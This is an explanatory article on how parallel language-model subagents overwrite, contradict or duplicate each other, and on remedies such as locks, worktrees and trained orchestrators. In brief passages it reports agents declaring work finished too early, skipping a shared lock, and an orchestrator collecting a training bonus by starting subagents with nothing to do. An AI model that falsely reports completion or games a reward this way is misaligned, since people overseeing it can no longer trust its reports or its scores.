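# Conflicting actions and duplicated work among parallel language-model subagents

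## How parallel subagents come into conflict

An *agent* is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. For example, it might read a file, edit it, run a test and use the result to choose its next step. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described agents in nearly these words in June 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison singled out the wording as a clear definition. Several agents can work on a large job at once. The *orchestrator* (also called the lead agent, planner or manager) is the agent that splits the job, hands out the parts and combines the results. A *subagent* is an agent that the orchestrator starts to do one part, with its own instructions. Subagents that run at the same time on the same material can undo, contradict or repeat each other's work.

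One reason to split a job anyway is that a model can hold only a limited amount of text. It works from its *context*, which consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run. The context has a maximum length, and quality can drop well before the model reaches it. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, explains that exploration notes and test logs make the useful information in a long conversation harder to find and the model less reliable. A subagent can read a log in its own context and send back a summary. The other reason is speed, since independent parts can be done at the same time. The guide recommends starting with parallel agents for work that is mostly reading, such as exploring code or summarising documents, and taking more care when several agents edit code at once.

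A subagent's separate context also limits what it knows. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context. It gets the orchestrator's summary of the task and usually the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository, taken when the subagent starts. It does not get the conversation with the user or the files the orchestrator has already read. If the user mentioned earlier that all prices are in cents, the subagent learns this only if the orchestrator repeats it or a file records it. Claude Code also has *forks*, subagents that inherit the whole conversation, but two forks that start together cannot see each other's later actions.

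Such gaps matter only when subagents have *shared state*, meaning anything several of them can read or change, such as a code repository, a task list or a running server. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the time a model spends reasoning makes the problem worse. A simple tool call takes milliseconds, but the reasoning between calls takes seconds or minutes, so other agents may change a file several times between an agent reading it and acting on what it read.

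### Three subagents in an online shop

A hypothetical online shop has two main code files. `pricing.py` looks up and computes prices, and `checkout.py` adds up an order. The owner asks for coupon codes, a members' discount and a bulk-order discount. The orchestrator starts one subagent for each discount, and all three work in the same folder.

At 10:00 the coupon subagent and the member subagent both open `pricing.py`. At 10:02 the coupon subagent saves the file with its new function added. At 10:03 the member subagent, which still has the 10:00 text in its context, saves its own complete version, and the coupon function is gone. This is a *lost update*, in which an edit disappears because another agent saved over it without having seen it. No error appears, and both subagents report success. The two edits can be unrelated. In Yang and colleagues' example, one agent speeds up a function while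 another fixes a bug in a different function of the same file. A tool that replaces one passage in the current file, instead of writing out the whole file, would have preserved the coupon function.

The bulk subagent also read `pricing.py` at 10:00 and found the function `get_price`. The member subagent's version renames it `unit_price`. At 10:05 the bulk subagent adds a call to `get_price` in `checkout.py`, and the checkout breaks. The bulk subagent relied on a *stale read*, information that another agent changed after it was read.

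The coupon subagent and the bulk subagent both need to round amounts to a whole cent, so each writes a helper function, one in a new file `coupons.py` and one in `checkout.py`. This is *duplicated work*, effort spent on something that another agent has done or is doing. In a research job, it would typically be the same web search run twice. Duplicated work may produce inconsistent results as well as wasting effort. If one helper rounds half a cent up and the other rounds it to the nearest even cent, a discount of 12.5 cents comes out as 13 in one part of the shop and 12 in another.

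The member subagent stores its discount as 500, meaning 500 cents, but the bulk subagent's checkout code treats every stored discount as dollars, so a member who should get five dollars off gets five hundred. Two edits that combine without an error but break the program or contradict each other form a *semantic conflict*. This one arose because the orchestrator never specified the unit, so each subagent picked its own. Neither subagent overwrote anything, and the conflict could occur even if everything they read was up to date. The UT Austin lecture *Parallel subagents* makes the general point that a shared rule that is still changing makes agents dependent on each other even when they edit different files.

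The orchestrator can also make a mistake before any subagent acts, by starting too many of them. Suppose it starts ten for this change, which mostly concerns two files. All ten read much of the same code, which adds expense, and the number of pairs that can collide rises from three with three agents to 45 with ten. By default, Claude Code refuses to start another subagent while 20 are running, and it allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation. OpenAI's *Subagents* setup guide gives Codex's defaults as six open agents and one layer, and it warns that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated rounds of new subagents. Such caps limit the expense, but a cap of 20 still allows ten subagents on a two-file job.

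An orchestrator could have foreseen some of this. The UT Austin lecture tests whether two tasks are safe to run in parallel by listing what each one reads and what each one writes. If *R* stands for the files a task reads and *W* for those it writes, tasks A and B are independent when

*W*(A) ∩ (*R*(B) ∪ *W*(B)) = ∅ and *W*(B) ∩ (*R*(A) ∪ *W*(A)) = ∅.

Two tasks pass the test if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. The coupon and member tasks fail because both write `pricing.py`. The member and bulk tasks fail because one writes that file and the other reads it. The test does not catch the duplicate rounding helpers, since two tasks with separate files can still produce the same function. It can miss the mix-up over cents and dollars for a similar reason. It also requires lists of the files each task will read and write before the work starts, when the orchestrator may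 have only a rough idea of which files a subagent will need.

### What a version-control merge catches

Programmers faced most of these problems long before there were language models, and they usually protect against them with version-control software, above all Git. Git records the history of a repository and can combine, or *merge*, copies that people have edited separately. It can't protect three subagents saving into one folder in this way, because they share a single copy and there is nothing to merge. If each subagent works in its own copy, Git can merge their changes.

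Git then performs what programmers call a three-way merge. Schesch, Featherman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools*, set out the rule. The tool compares the two edited versions with their base, the nearest version from which both descend, and goes through the places where anything differs. If only one side changed a place, the tool takes that change. If both sides made the same change, it takes it once. If they made different changes, it reports a *merge conflict*, and a person or an agent has to decide. Git applies the rule to lines of text, with no understanding of what the lines do, and it also reports a conflict when the two sides edit adjacent lines. Applied to the shop, the rule gives these outcomes:

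| Event in the shop | Failure | Outcome when Git merges separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| Two subagents edit `pricing.py` from the same starting version | Lost update | Git keeps both edits if they lie apart, and reports a merge conflict if they touch the same or adjacent lines |
| New code calls a function by its old name | Stale read, which becomes a semantic conflict | Clean merge; the program fails when it reaches the call |
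| Two subagents write a rounding helper | Duplicated work | Clean merge that keeps both helpers; Git drops one only if the two additions are identical and in the same place |
| One file holds cents, another expects dollars | Semantic conflict | Clean merge; the program runs and charges the wrong amount |
| Ten subagents work on a two-file change | Needless subagents | No warning, though probably more merge conflicts |

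A merge handles the lost update well, because no edit disappears silently unless whoever resolves a reported conflict discards one side. It doesn't catch the renamed function. Schesch and colleagues use almost the same case as their example of an incorrect merge. One programmer renames `mult` to `multiply`, another adds a call to `mult` on a different line, and Git combines the two edits into a program that fails. *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (2021) separates textual conflicts, where edits overlap, from conflicts that appear only when somebody compiles or runs the merged program. In a language like Python, which looks up function names as the program runs, the broken call can go unnoticed until a test or a customer triggers it. The units error is even harder to catch, because only a test that compares the final price with the correct one would reveal it.

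Git also reports conflicts between compatible edits, such as when one side renames a variable and the other changes its value on the same line. A count of merge conflicts is therefore a rough guide to how badly parallel agents have interfered with each other, since it includes harmless conflicts and leaves out errors that merge cleanly, like the five-hundred-dollar discount. Schesch and colleagues expect an incorrect merge to take a developer much more effort to fix than a reported conflict. Git marks where a conflict is, but the developer has to search for the bug left by an incorrect merge.

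### The remedies

The simplest remedy is a *task boundary*, a written statement of what a subagent should do and what it must leave to others. In the shop, it might specify that only the member subagent edits `pricing.py`, that all amounts are whole numbers of cents, and that the bulk subagent starts once the function names are final. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* warns that two agents editing the same file leads to overwrites, and recommends giving each agent its own set of files. That advice is about "teammates", which are more independent than ordinary subagents because they pick up tasks from a shared list and message each other directly.

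A *lock* is a claim that keeps other agents from using a resource until the holder releases it. With a lock on `pricing.py`, the member subagent would have waited for the coupon subagent to finish and then read the new version. If the holder crashes, the other agents may wait indefinitely. A *lease* prevents this because it is a lock that expires after a set time. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* describes a related precaution, a periodic clean-up that releases locks Claude Code set for sessions whose process has since ended. Locks are awkward for language models even when nothing crashes, because an agent that reasons for minutes while holding one blocks the others.

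*Optimistic concurrency control* lets all agents proceed without waiting, but the system rejects a change if the information it was based on is out of date. The member subagent's save at 10:03 would have failed because `pricing.py` had changed since the subagent opened it at 10:00. The subagent would then have had to read the file again and redo its edit, wasting the reasoning behind its first attempt. To stop the bulk subagent's outdated call as well, the system has to check the files an agent has read, not just the one it is saving. Locks and optimistic checks both come from databases, where the theory also includes stricter notions such as two-phase locking and serializability.

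A *worktree* is a separate working copy of a code repository, with its own files and its own branch of the history, whose changes somebody merges with the others later. Giving each subagent its own worktree replaces silent overwriting with an ordinary merge, which has the same strengths and gaps as any other merge. Claude Code by default bases a subagent's worktree on the repository's main published version, so a subagent may begin without edits that the orchestrator has made but not yet published. A worktree also separates only files, so if all three subagents test their discounts against one running copy of the shop, they still share that copy.

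A *shared record* is a store that all agents can consult to see what others have claimed, found or finished. An entry for the rounding helper could have kept the bulk subagent from writing a second one. Without a safeguard, two agents may claim the same task at the same instant. Anthropic's agent teams lock the file during a claim. In the UT Austin lecture's approach, each agent tries to create a folder named after the task, and only one can succeed. The record is also reliable only if agents keep it up to date, and Anthropic lists as a known limitation of its teams that agents sometimes fail to mark tasks as completed.

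Lastly, agents can send each other *messages*. For example, the member subagent might announce that `get_price` is now `unit_price`. Subagents normally report only to the agent that started them, although in Claude Code, subagents that the orchestrator has named can also message one another. The weakness of messages is that they can arrive too late. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which one agent broadcasts a plan and a second sends a correction, but a third has already started on the original plan when the correction arrives.

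## Research agents: repeated searches and too many subagents

Subagents that search the web mostly read, so they rarely overwrite each other's work. But two of them can run the same searches, or the orchestrator can start far more of them than the question requires. Both failures waste *tokens*, the pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that companies count to measure and charge for what a model reads and writes.

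### Anthropic's Research feature

Anthropic reported both problems in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), which describes Research, a Claude feature that answers complex questions by searching the web, Google Workspace and other connected services. A lead agent starts several subagents that search at the same time, then decides from their findings whether to start more. At the time, the lead agent waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish before doing anything else. It could not redirect a subagent halfway, and the subagents could not coordinate with one another, so dividing the work well depended almost entirely on their initial instructions.

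In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says its early agents started 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted each other with updates. The lead agent also wrote instructions that were too short. When it told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Two copies of the same model that get the same short instructions and can't see each other's work will probably begin with similar searches.

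Anthropic addressed these problems mainly by rewriting the prompts, the standing instructions its developers give the agents. The lead agent now had to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear task boundaries. For the chip shortage, it might tell one subagent to cover the car makers' troubles in 2021 and ignore later years, and another to cover the factories that opened in 2025. The developers also added rules that match the number of subagents to the difficulty of the question, because the agents were poor at judging this themselves. Anthropic suggests one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

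Anthropic has not published counts of repeated searches before and after the change, so nobody outside the company can say how much the written boundaries helped. It has published a result for the whole system. According to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a lead Claude Opus 4 agent with cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 agents doing the searching outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tasks.

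The team also used far more tokens. According to Anthropic figures reported by Constellation Research, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. If those ratios held in the evaluation, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the lone agent. Anthropic also found that token use by itself explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from reading more, and a single agent with the same token budget might have closed part of the gap. The subagents could have duplicated a fair amount of searching and still produced this result, as long as the extra ones also found something new.

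Clearer boundaries between subagents' tasks can't remove all of the repetition either, because subagents with completely separate questions still have to read some of the same background. In January 2026 Anthropic estimated that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks. Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, attributes the increase to context copied to several agents, messages between them, and summaries written to hand over results.

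### Training an orchestrator to divide the work

Anthropic's rules tie the number of subagents to a few types of question. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, tried to teach the orchestrator when to delegate through training. Its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes Agent Swarm, in which the model creates its own subagents, and the method behind it, parallel-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and training makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely.

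Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were earlier versions of the model, kept fixed during the orchestrator's training. Training them all together would have made it hard to tell which agents had done well, because a job can fail through a bad division of labour or one careless search, and a correct final answer does not prove that every subagent did well. With the subagents fixed, the orchestrator could treat their reports much like search engine output.

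For a task *x* and a final answer *y*, the reward is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = λ₁ · *r*<sub>parallel</sub> + λ₂ · *r*<sub>finish</sub> + *r*<sub>perf</sub>(*x*, *y*).

The last term scores the answer. The other two correct bad habits, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much they count. Suppose, for illustration, that early in training the orchestrator solves 50% of its tasks when it works alone and 40% when it delegates, because it still delegates clumsily. If only the answer counted, it would learn to stop delegating before it became good at it, which Moonshot calls *serial collapse*. The term *r*<sub>parallel</sub> rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. If that bonus is worth 0.2, the average reward is 0.6 for delegating and 0.5 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps practising delegation.

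The orchestrator can collect the bonus by starting subagents that have nothing useful to do, which the report calls *spurious parallelism*. Anthropic's early agents made the same error, but here the reward itself would encourage it. The term *r*<sub>finish</sub> counters this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete, which favours dividing the task into parts they can carry out. Moonshot also lowers the weights on both the bonus and *r*<sub>finish</sub> to zero over the course of training, so by the end the reward depends only on the answer.

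Neither bonus accounts for duplicated work. If two subagents run the same search, the orchestrator still gets full credit for starting both and for both finishing. Only *r*<sub>perf</sub> could discourage the repetition, and only when the repetition makes the final answer worse.

Moonshot also had to decide how to count the cost of an attempt. Adding up everybody's steps would give the orchestrator no reason to work in parallel, since splitting a job does not reduce the total. The report instead limits the number of *critical steps*, those that determine how long the job takes. It divides an attempt into stages *t* = 1, …, *T*. In each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents, and the stage lasts as long as the slowest member of the group:

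CriticalSteps = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ( *S*<sub>main</sub><sup>(*t*)</sup> + max<sub>*i*</sub> *S*<sub>sub,*i*</sub><sup>(*t*)</sup> ).

Here *S*<sub>main</sub> is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, usually one, and *S*<sub>sub,*i*</sub> is the number taken by subagent *i*. Take a job that needs 24 searches, with one step per search and one step for the orchestrator to start a group:

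| Plan | Steps in total | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator runs all 24 searches itself | 24 | 24 |
| Three subagents run 8 searches each | 25 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Three subagents run 18, 3 and 3 searches | 25 | 1 + 18 = 19 |
| Two rounds, each with three subagents running 4 searches | 26 | (1 + 4) + (1 + 4) = 10 |
| Nine subagents, with three of them repeating each set of 8 searches | 73 | 1 + 8 = 9 |

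The even split takes ten fewer critical steps than the lopsided one for the same searches, so the measure rewards the orchestrator for balancing the load. The report points out that extra subtasks bring little benefit unless they shorten the longest branch, but the measure doesn't penalize them either. In the last row, the team runs every search three times and uses almost three times as many steps as in the second row. The critical steps stay at nine because the measure counts waiting time, and duplicated work that runs alongside useful work adds none.

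Moonshot wrote training tasks that one agent would struggle to complete within its step limit, such as consulting many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts included no instruction to work in parallel. During training, accuracy and the degree of parallelism rose together.

On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, the finished Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. However, a single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9%. One agent with a cleaner context can therefore get most of the swarm's advantage on this benchmark, and dividing the work adds perhaps 3.5 points. On WideSearch, which tests the collection of long lists of facts, the swarm raised item-level F1, a score that falls for both wrong and missing items, from 72.7% to 79.0%. The largest gain outside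 BrowseComp, from 41.6% to 58.3%, came on Moonshot's own benchmark, whose tasks the company designed to reward parallel work.

Speed is a clearer benefit. The time the swarm needed to reach a given score on WideSearch fell from a third of the single agent's time to less than a quarter as the target score rose. Kimi's announcement of the model mentions up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls for one task. Numbers that large do not prove excess. They would be absurd for finding a single fact but might be sensible for a task with more than a hundred documents, and Moonshot's benchmark includes such tasks.

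These results do not isolate the effect of the two bonuses, and scores and running times don't measure how often the subagents fetched the same page. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) uses the method as its main worked example but notes that Moonshot has not disclosed enough about the data, the training and the effect of removing individual parts for others to reproduce it. The paper also describes *r*<sub>parallel</sub> as a reward for being faster than a serial run, whereas Moonshot's report labels it a reward for creating subagents. A reward for speed would be harder to earn by creating idle subagents.

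### Sending each searcher to a missing piece

A common way to use more computing power on a hard question is to run several complete attempts in parallel, then take a vote or have a model merge the results. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, argue that the benefit soon levels off because the attempts keep finding the same evidence. They compare the answer to a jigsaw, where independent searchers tend to bring back duplicates of some pieces and none of the others.

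Suppose a question asks for a chemist who grew up in a port town, taught in Vienna and won a certain medal. Eight independent searchers might all find the list of medal winners, because it is the easiest page to find, and none might look up where the winners grew up. Argus, the system that Zhang and colleagues built at the company MiroMind AI, has an orchestrator called the Navigator, which would notice the gap and send somebody to fill it. It works in rounds:

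1. The Navigator rewrites the question into one or more queries that approach it from different angles, and gives each query to a subagent called a Searcher. The Searcher searches, opens pages and returns a full record of what it did.
2. The Navigator sorts the returned material into a graph. The graph contains pieces of evidence, each with its web address, and claims, with links showing which evidence supports or contradicts which claim.
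3. It looks over the whole graph for weaknesses. A claim may lack an independent source, two sources may disagree, or no claim may address some part of the question. The Navigator writes one new query for each weakness and sends out another batch of Searchers.
4. When it judges the graph complete or the budget runs out, it sets aside its working notes and answers from the question and the graph alone.

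If two Searchers return the same page, the Navigator enters it in the graph once, so a claim does not appear better supported merely because several Searchers found it. Only the Navigator can read this shared record, and the Searchers do not communicate with each other. The Navigator can therefore use the graph to avoid repeating an earlier round's searches, but within a round, only the wording of the queries keeps the Searchers from duplicating each other's work.

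Zhang and colleagues trained the Navigator by reinforcement learning. On each attempt, the Navigator answers twice, once from the graph before the follow-up searches and once from the graph after them. A model grades both answers, and the reward is the second grade plus half of the improvement, kept between 0 and 1. If the grade rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the reward is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. If both grades are 0.6, the reward is 0.6. Follow-up searches that repeat earlier ones therefore earn no bonus, whereas in Moonshot's scheme a redundant subagent could earn one early in training. However, Argus does not penalize repeated searches unless they make the answer worse.

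Averaged over eight benchmarks, Argus scored 5.5 points higher than a Searcher working alone when it began with one Searcher, and 12.7 points higher when it began with eight. On BrowseComp, Zhang and colleagues also compared it with simpler ways of using eight Searchers, and repeated the test with two other models as the Searcher. The numbers are percentages of correct answers:

| Searcher model | One Searcher | Vote among eight | Model merges eight | Argus, starting with one | Argus, starting with eight |
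|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus's own | 55.0 | 56.2 | 56.5 | 62.2 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | 64.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 68.0 | 78.5 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 70.2 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |

Voting among eight independent Searchers was barely better than using one Searcher in the first row, and worse in the other two. Argus beat voting on all three models, even when it began with a single Searcher. The comparison slightly favors Argus, because its Navigator sends out more Searchers after the first batch, while voting uses only the first batch. But the extra searches are unlikely to explain all of Argus's advantage, since running eight independent Searchers instead of one helped so little.

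Zhang and colleagues infer from the flat scores that the Searchers duplicated each other. Their main results don't show this directly, because they cover accuracy and tokens rather than the share of pages or queries that Searchers had in common. A vote could also fail without any duplication if each of the eight Searchers found a different part of the evidence and none could answer the question alone. In that case, merging the eight records should help. Merging added five points with DeepSeek's model but only 1.5 with Argus's own Searcher. The smaller gain fits duplication better, but it might also mean that the merging model was weak.

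Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the graph helps when the Navigator writes its answer. They kept the search results identical and changed only what the Navigator saw. It scored 74.5% with the full graph, 72.0% without the labels on links and most notes on claims, and 69.3% with the plain text of the evidence and claims, so the graph added about five points at this stage. The plain-text version still scored almost 13 points higher than merging eight independent attempts, which scored 56.5%. Much of Argus's advantage therefore seems to come from what the Navigator sends Searchers to look for, although its training could account for some of it.

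With 64 initial Searchers, Argus reached 86.2% on BrowseComp, but the Searchers used 25.6 million tokens per question, compared with 0.4 million for one Searcher. Zhang and colleagues present Argus as a tool for hard research problems where accuracy matters more than cost and speed.

Some repetition is useful. *W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) studied one agent that makes several tool calls in the same step, with no subagents. In one case, a tool failed to read a PDF about tuition fees at Virginia Tech and made up an answer. An agent making one call at a time accepted it. An agent that made several similar calls got different made-up answers, identified the problem and found the correct figure elsewhere. The repetition helped because one agent could compare all the results. Two subagents that each report a plausible summary give the orchestrator less to compare, and if both rely on the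 same faulty page, their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

More calls did not always help, though. With a limit of 100 steps, GPT-5 answered 66 of 100 BrowseComp questions correctly at one call per step, 68 at three and 63 at eight. Differences this small on 100 questions could be chance, but with three calls per step the agent cost 36% less and finished 41% sooner. Lin and colleagues gained a further six points by starting with three calls per step and reducing the number as the agent progressed. This suggests that searching widely is most useful early, before the agent has identified what information is missing. Because a single agent chooses all the calls in a step, it can spread them over different queries without written boundaries. For modest research jobs, that may be a cheaper way to search in parallel than starting subagents.

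### Current limits and warnings

Anthropic's guidance has become more cautious about starting subagents. Its January 2026 guide, quoted by panicdev (2026) in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*, says that developers often use several agents where one would do better, and that some teams spent months building elaborate systems, then found that a single agent with a better prompt did as well. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (Anthropic, April 2026) recommends the simplest arrangement that could work. For most purposes, it suggests starting with an orchestrator and subagents, because this arrangement needs the least coordination.

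The April guide also covers agents that read and write a common store without an orchestrator. Two of them may pursue the same lead, but Anthropic considers duplication fixable with locks or a clear partition of the work. It worries more about loops in which one agent posts a finding, another responds, and the first replies, using tokens without getting closer to an answer. The guide recommends a fixed time limit or a rule that stops the work after several rounds without new findings. Such a rule might have stopped the early Research agents that kept searching for nonexistent sources.

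On 22 October 2026, Anthropic published an article on when to merge subagents back into the main agent. According to the summary in Anthropic's list of articles, using fewer subagents and giving the main agent context and tools only as it needs them can improve quality and reduce cost and delay. Less than three weeks later, however, the company described a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

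Claude Code caps subagents at 20 at a time by default, but Anthropic's documentation sets no limit on the total over a session. The cap would stop an orchestrator from running 50 subagents at once for a simple question, but not from starting 50 in succession. Resumed subagents can also push the number above 20, and the cap does not apply in a mode called ultracode. The documentation leaves the decision to delegate largely to the model's judgement. It advises keeping quick, targeted changes in the main conversation, along with work whose phases share a lot of context, and it warns that detailed reports from many subagents can fill up the orchestrator's context.

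In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Rahul Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that subagents are useful mainly because they keep material out of the orchestrator's context, not because they are fast. By that standard, a subagent whose report is as long as the material it read is not worth starting. Garg also argues that the orchestrator should have explicit instructions about when to delegate. He calls the work exploratory and bases it on a single incident.

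Two accounts from November 2026 show how large the bills can become when agents are long-lived and message each other, unlike subagents that do one job and stop. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (rulestack, 2026) describes a single prompt that ran for 23 hours, with 22 long-lived teammates accounting for about two thirds of the tokens. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) examines one week of the company's own use. Turns that began with a message from another agent accounted for 57% of its Claude spending, and turns started by people accounted for about 20%. A typical message from another agent reached an agent that already had about 500,000 tokens in its context, so even a brief question could be expensive to answer. The company has since replaced one type of message with a lock, which lets agents claim shared machine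 capacity directly instead of asking another agent for it. It is too early to tell how much this saves.

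## Coding agents: what builders report from large runs

Subagents that write code can destroy each other's work as well as repeat it. Much of the large-scale evidence comes from companies that build coding agents. They have described runs with 16 to several hundred agents on one program, but without comparable runs that differed in only one respect. Such accounts can still show that something is possible and reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. But if a company changed its model and prompts along with its locks, readers can't tell from its account how much of the improvement came from the locks.

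### Cursor's search for a workable design

In early 2026, Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described how the coding-tool company Cursor ran hundreds of agents on a single project. Lin later gave the details in *Towards self-driving codebases*. The main test was to write a web browser from scratch. The agents ran for about a week and produced more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Cursor expected the browser to have flaws and did not intend it for outside use.

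Lin began with one agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, which lost track of its work and often reported success far too early. He then had an agent plan how the parts of the browser depended on each other, and manually started agents on the parts that could proceed in parallel. These agents got more done, but the result was not much better because they could not communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole.

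Cursor next let the agents coordinate themselves. They had equal rank and used a shared file to check what the others were doing, claim tasks and note their progress. Cursor put a lock on this file to prevent two agents from claiming the same task. The agents had problems with the lock that more prompting did not fix. Some held it too long or never released it, and some failed while holding it. Others tried to take the lock when they already had it, or changed the file without taking it.

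The lock was a bottleneck even when the agents used it correctly. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three according to the earlier post, and of one to three according to the later one. Suppose a task takes an agent ten minutes, and the agent holds the lock for four of them. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the team finishes at most 15 tasks an hour. A single agent finishes six, so a team of any size can do at most 2.5 times the work of one agent. In general, if each task requires *h* minutes with the lock and *w* minutes without it, the limit is (*h* + *w*)/*h*. If waiting for the lock was the only thing that slowed Cursor's agents, they must have held it for at least a third of their working time, which is plausible for agents that reason while they hold a lock.

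Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, which rejects outdated updates instead of making agents wait. Lin calls this simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went long periods without progress. Lin attributes this to the lack of hierarchy, since no agent was responsible for the hard parts. Small, safe changes rarely conflict, so a count of conflicts would have made this design look better than it was.

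The later designs were hierarchical, so they are more relevant to subagents under an orchestrator. In one, a planner wrote a complete plan, and an executor took charge of it and assigned tasks to workers. A judge decided at the end of each round whether to start another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, which is the delay that Moonshot's critical steps measure. The plan was also fixed for the round, so some agents continued in an unproductive direction until the next round began.

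Cursor next removed the planner and the judge and let the executor plan continuously. The executor began to pause at random, do the coding itself, start only a few narrow tasks and declare the project finished too soon. It also failed to merge the workers' changes properly. Lin concluded that the executor had too many jobs at once, including planning, researching, reviewing code, merging and judging whether the work was done.

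In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the user's whole request and writes no code. It creates tasks, and when part of the job is large enough, it starts a subplanner that takes full responsibility for that part and can start its own subplanners. Each worker takes one task, works in its own copy of the repository and does not communicate with other agents until it is done. It then sends the planner that requested the task a report on what it did, including its concerns and any departures from the instructions. The planner fetches the latest code and can plan further work.

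While Cursor was trying the designs Lin describes, it was also rewriting its prompts and switching from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, so the designs alone may not explain the differences in results. Lin considers GPT-5.2 much better at long autonomous work and says that the prompts mattered more than either the models or the software around them. Lin's account of the lock's failure is still convincing, because the loss of output was so large and the cause so direct. The claim that recursive planners beat the earlier pipeline depends more on Lin's judgement.

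One of Cursor's prompt changes was to specify the number of tasks. When Lin asked a planner for "many tasks", it created only a few, but asking for 20 to 100 produced much more ambitious plans. Anthropic had the opposite problem with its early research agents, which it had to stop from starting 50 subagents for a simple query.

### Why Cursor tolerated some collisions

At its peak, the system made about 1,000 *commits* an hour. A commit is a set of changes that an agent saves to the repository's history. Cursor had originally assigned an integrator agent to check quality and combine the workers' changes, so that hundreds of workers would not all try to merge at once. Every change had to pass through this one agent, which would have had 3.6 seconds for each commit at the peak rate. Cursor found that the workers could resolve conflicts themselves and removed the integrator.

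Cursor also stopped requiring all code to be correct before every commit. Under that rule, a typo or a changed function name could stop the whole system, because other workers' tests would fail and no one could commit until somebody fixed it. Lin reports that many workers left their own tasks to fix the same error, duplicating work and overwriting each other's changes.

Without the rule, a worker could leave an unrelated error for another agent to fix. According to Lin, the number of errors stayed small and steady. The code was rarely free of errors, so he suggests keeping a separate release branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot and fixes the errors.

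Cursor treated overlapping edits in the same way. Workers sometimes changed the same file or reorganised the same code, and Cursor accepted the wasted tokens because preventing every collision would have made the system more complicated and probably slower. This tradeoff is reasonable when errors show up quickly and are easy to fix, as when a browser fails to compile, but a shop that mistakenly gives a customer $500 off instead of $5 may not notice the error or be able to recover the money.

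Neither post says how many conflicts occurred. The earlier one says that workers pushed to the same branch with minimal conflicts, and the later one describes "moments of turbulence". A high commit count doesn't show that conflicts were rare, since a commit that repairs another agent's mistake counts as much as one that adds a feature. This also applies to Amazon's emulator of its cloud services, which Willison describes as the work of a huge swarm of agents that made 29,684 commits in three weeks.

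Although the workers had separate copies of the code, they still shared one machine. Hundreds of them compiled the browser at the same time, and the disk could not keep up. Git and Cargo, the standard build tool for Rust, also use locks, which cause little trouble for one programmer but can hold up hundreds of agents. In a later run, the agents split the browser into many self-contained packages, which greatly reduced the time they spent waiting for compilation. That run had several times the throughput of earlier ones. Most of the code was broken for part of the run, but the agents got it working again within a few days.

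### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described a smaller project at Anthropic. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler meant to compile the Linux kernel. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. There was no orchestrator. Each agent chose its own work, usually the most obvious next problem, so the project is better evidence about agents of equal rank than about subagents.

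Each agent had its own copy of the repository. To claim a task, it wrote a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks`, and it deleted the file when it finished. Two agents could claim the same task at the same moment. Git would then accept the first claim to reach the shared repository and reject the second until that agent fetched the latest version. The second agent would then see that the task was taken and pick another.

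Cursor's agents also had trouble with a shared file, but all of them needed the same lock to claim a task. Carlini's agents waited for each other only when they wanted the same task. However, a claim covered only the task, so two agents with different tasks could still edit the same code. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

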